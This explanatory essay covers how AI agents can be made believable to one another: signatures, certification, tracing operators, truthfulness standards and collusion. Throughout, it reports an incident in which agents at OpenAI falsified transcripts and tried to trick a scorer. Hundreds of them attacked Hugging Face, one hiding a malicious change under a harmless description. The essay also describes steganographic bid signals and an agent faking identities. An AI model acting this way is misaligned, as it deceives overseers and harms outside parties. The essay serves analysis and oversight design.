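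The scheme had gaps, since only an agent's own first claim tied a key to a name, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even when everyone checks, a signature proves only who sent a message and that nobody altered it, not that the message is true. But an agent that signs a lie can't credibly deny sending it later, which makes it easier to hold that agent accountable for the lie.

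A receiver can check some claims without trusting the sender. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who can't judge how reliable a programming agent is can still run its code to see whether it works. Similarly, hundreds of the agents at OpenAI once changed what they were working on after a second agent reproduced a result that the first had reported. Making such checks easier should reduce lying even where larger fines would not, as the inspection game showed. But a receiver can't test a promise, or a report of something that only the sender saw.

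For those claims, the receiver may check a record of what the agent did, but the record is useful only if the agent can't change it. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied, so those transcripts didn't match what the agents had run. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, though it noted that subtler ones would be harder to spot. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read the transcripts.

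A third party can also certify an agent. Chan and colleagues suggest certificates that state which tools an agent can use, how much autonomy its user has given it, or how it handles sensitive information. The certificate has to be true, and the receiver has to know that it belongs to the sender. Chan and colleagues warn that nobody can yet give meaningful guarantees about an AI system's general behaviour, so certificates could create false confidence.

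Their cautionary example is TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. Research they cite found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without a certificate. This can happen because dishonest agents need the certificate more and so are more likely to apply. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 agents are honest, that 80 percent of the dishonest agents and 40 percent of the honest ones apply, and that a careless certifier approves them all. About 54 percent of the certified agents would then be honest, compared with about 88 percent of the uncertified ones.

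| | Honest agents | Dishonest agents | Share honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 280 | 240 | 54% |
| Not certified | 420 | 60 | 88% |

A receiver who trusted the certificate would do worse than one who avoided it. Like any signal that separates honest agents from dishonest ones, a certificate must be harder for dishonest agents to get.

The checker may also be an AI agent. METR had far too many transcripts to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that about 5 percent of the agents under investigation had used. One of the analyst agents described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR didn't catch any analyst agent lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

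### Who pays for an agent's lie

An agent has no money to pay a fine, so any financial penalty has to fall on a person or company, and the first difficulty is finding out which one. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain that the evidence is split between the victim, who sees what the agent did but not who runs it, and the vendor hosting the agent's model, which can see which account is using the model but not what the agent does elsewhere. When the agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as the source. The connection emerged only when the two companies' investigations met.

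Chocron and colleagues propose to join the two halves with a "canary", a distinctive signal that an authority puts where the agent will read it:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority places the canary in something the agent is about to read. For example, it might put the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a reply from customer support.
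3. The agent passes the text to its model, so the code appears in the vendor's logs.
4. The authority gives the vendor the code and a narrow time window. The vendor searches its logs and finds the account.

An operator who wants to avoid detection can remove the code by having a program rewrite everything before the model sees it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a telephone call. If the operator removes these features, the agent can no longer do its job properly.

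Common features will sometimes match the wrong session. Suppose the authority uses five features, each of which appears by chance in a tenth of all sessions. One innocent session in 100,000 would contain all five. If the time window covers 10,000 sessions, there is about a one in ten chance of a false match. With a million sessions, the vendor should expect about ten false matches.

Chocron and colleagues report that, in tests on real agents, exact codes identified the right session almost every time when the operator wasn't trying to hide, and the subtler signals survived attempts to remove them. But the method doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. It also requires an honest vendor and an authority that can get the agent to read its text. An operator who plans to deceive people therefore has a reason to host his own model, although he may have to use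 a weaker one.

Better tracing makes moderate penalties effective. If an operator gains 2 from a lie, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being traced must exceed 2 to deter him. The penalty must be above 20 if the victim can trace one lie in ten, but only above 2.5 if she can trace eight in ten.

This calculation assumes that the operator chose the lie. Chocron and colleagues also describe harm that no operator intended, such as a customer-retention agent that learns that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and ends up harassing people. Suppose that 1,000 companies use the same model and each expects to pay 5 a year for lies it never asked for. If reviewing its agent's messages would cost a company 8, it will pay the 5 instead. The developer might be able to prevent most of the lies by retraining the model for 1,000, but it has little reason to do so while its customers bear the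 total cost of 5,000.

If the developer always paid instead, an operator could order an agent to lie and keep the profit. It therefore seems sensible to hold operators liable for lies they order or could easily prevent, and developers liable for lies that come from the model's training. It may be difficult to decide who is responsible, because a lie can result from both a vague instruction, such as "close the sale", and the model's tendency to exaggerate.

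Developers' own documents don't settle who would compensate a company whose agent had been misled by their model. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes the company as "ultimately responsible for Claude", but also states that operators take on responsibility for appropriate use within their platforms when they accept Anthropic's policies. Chan and colleagues expect responsibility to spread further, to the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its actions and perhaps an insurer.

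### Training agents not to lie

A firm disposition to tell the truth would keep an agent honest even in a last exchange, where nobody could check the message or trace the sender. It would deter lying as guilt does in a decent person. If it outweighed every possible gain from lying, receivers could believe the agent without knowing its history.

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, was an early proposal for standards of this kind. It distinguishes honesty (asserting what the system believes) from truthfulness (asserting what is true). Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to establish, the paper proposes judging whether a statement is a "negligent falsehood", roughly one that the system should have recognised as likely to be false. A judge can then check the statement against the available evidence without having to prove that the system meant to deceive.

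Such a standard would cover a salesman who sincerely overrates his product when he should know better, but not an Impostor in *Among Us* who makes evasive but true statements. Whoever applies the standard also gains power over what agents may say, and a government might abuse that power to suppress claims it dislikes.

Developers now publish standards for their own models. Fortune (2026) reported on Anthropic's new constitution in January. In negotiations, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. If Claude is selling something for a client who would accept 60, it could refuse to reveal that figure, but it shouldn't claim that the client would accept no less than 80.

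Anthropic's guidance for Claude covers other AI agents in general terms. Claude should apply the same core values to an AI system as to a human in the same role, while staying sensitive to relevant differences. It should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, and may be suspicious of agents that prove hostile. It should also treat instructions from other agents as information rather than commands. Following this rule protects Claude against prompt injection.

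OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) list honesty among the default behaviours the Spec covers and introduce tests of how well models follow the Spec. Both companies admit that their models may fall short, and OpenAI notes in the *Model Spec* (2025) that its released models don't yet fully reflect the document.

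Tests would need to be large to reassure a receiver who relies on rare alarms. If a model tells no lies in 300 test messages, its true rate of lying could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent. That is the most a receiver can tolerate for an alarm about a one-in-a-hundred event when false alarms and missed events do equal harm. At the limit of 0.25 percent, which applied when false alarms did more harm, the test would need about 1,200 messages without a lie. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does when it could gain by lying.

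There are reasons to doubt that a developer's written standards would keep agents' messages believable. El and Zou's models became less truthful when training rewarded them for winning over an audience, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The agent that created false identities to get its code approved was running one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A developer can also change its standards. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic doesn't specify who is in charge of revising the document or who must approve the changes.

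The hardest problem is that a receiver can't see whether a sender is disposed to be truthful. Any agent can claim to run a truthful model, and a dishonest one has more to gain from the claim. Training can make messages believable to strangers only if they can reliably tell which model sent a message and whether its operator had altered that model. This again raises the problems of identity and certification.

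### When agents trust each other at others' expense

All these safeguards help a receiver believe a sender, but two agents that can rely on each other's messages may use those messages to collude against someone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists collusion as one of three ways groups of AI agents can fail, along with miscoordination and conflict.

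Suppose two agents bid for the same contract every week. Each can do the work for 6, and the buyer will pay up to 10. If they compete, the price falls to about 6. If they take turns, the one whose turn it is bids 10, the other bids higher, and the buyer pays 4 extra every week. An agent that undercuts its partner out of turn gains almost 4 at once, but loses its future turns if the partner goes back to competing. Waiting is better as long as the chance of another week is at least about 62 percent.

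The signal for whose turn it is can be hard to notice. For example, the agents might arbitrarily agree that a bid ending in 3 means "you next". Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing groups of cooperating agents for collusion, cites several studies of how language models might use it.

The agents at OpenAI developed their conventions within days, and METR could follow the process. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Nearly every message began with "zz" because the agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. The agents also adopted fairly stable names, standard labels for questions and answers, and words such as HOLD and VETO for managing shared work.

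Some conventions needed several attempts. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox announced it to the others, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea and looked for a colleague's mailbox, but the colleague hadn't made one yet. Other agents later copied the practice when they saw it in use. This resembles Lewis's account of how precedent leads people to a shared solution, except that the agents had no time to form long-standing habits.

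Reputation can't explain why the agents shared so much. Agents whose runs were about to end passed on their notes, and some took risks for the group that could ruin their own chances. METR saw hardly any explicit trading of favours and didn't notice any free-riding. Many of the agents had the same problem, a task that was impossible to solve as intended, and the same goal of finding a way to trick the scorer. About 95 percent were also copies of a single model, which METR suggests may be why they understood messages that seem too brief to make sense on their own. According to one researcher, their training had in some cases included collaboration with other agents.

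The agents trusted one another and cooperated openly on their own board, but they still deceived outsiders. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised that this was outside their task, but very few held back. After the other agents on the board had approved the plan, one agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description.

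METR sorted messages by purpose, such as asking a question or sharing a result, and not by whether they were true, so its evidence doesn't show how often messages on the board were honest. The records also omit some activity, and AI analysts selected many of the examples. But the scale of the joint work is hard to explain unless most agents could rely on most of what they read.

Better infrastructure could also strengthen groups of colluding agents. Signatures protect them from impostors, and a mechanism that enforces promises between agents would also enforce a promise to keep prices high. Chan and colleagues propose some measures that can help counter such groups. One is to give agent traffic separate channels, which a service could shut down during an incident. Another is to add oversight layers through which a person or a trusted system can block an agent's actions. These measures work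 only on traffic that passes through them, and the agents at OpenAI communicated through a tool meant for installing software.

An overseer could also attack the convention by posting enough false messages to make the board useless. This might have worked in July, when agents had signed fewer than 1 percent of their messages. But one accidental impersonation was enough to start them signing, so deliberate forgeries would probably have made the practice spread faster. Agents that learned of the trick would also have reason to doubt genuine messages from their overseers, including an order to stop. Anthropic already wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, so an overseer who needs an agent to obey such an order must be able to prove who sent it.
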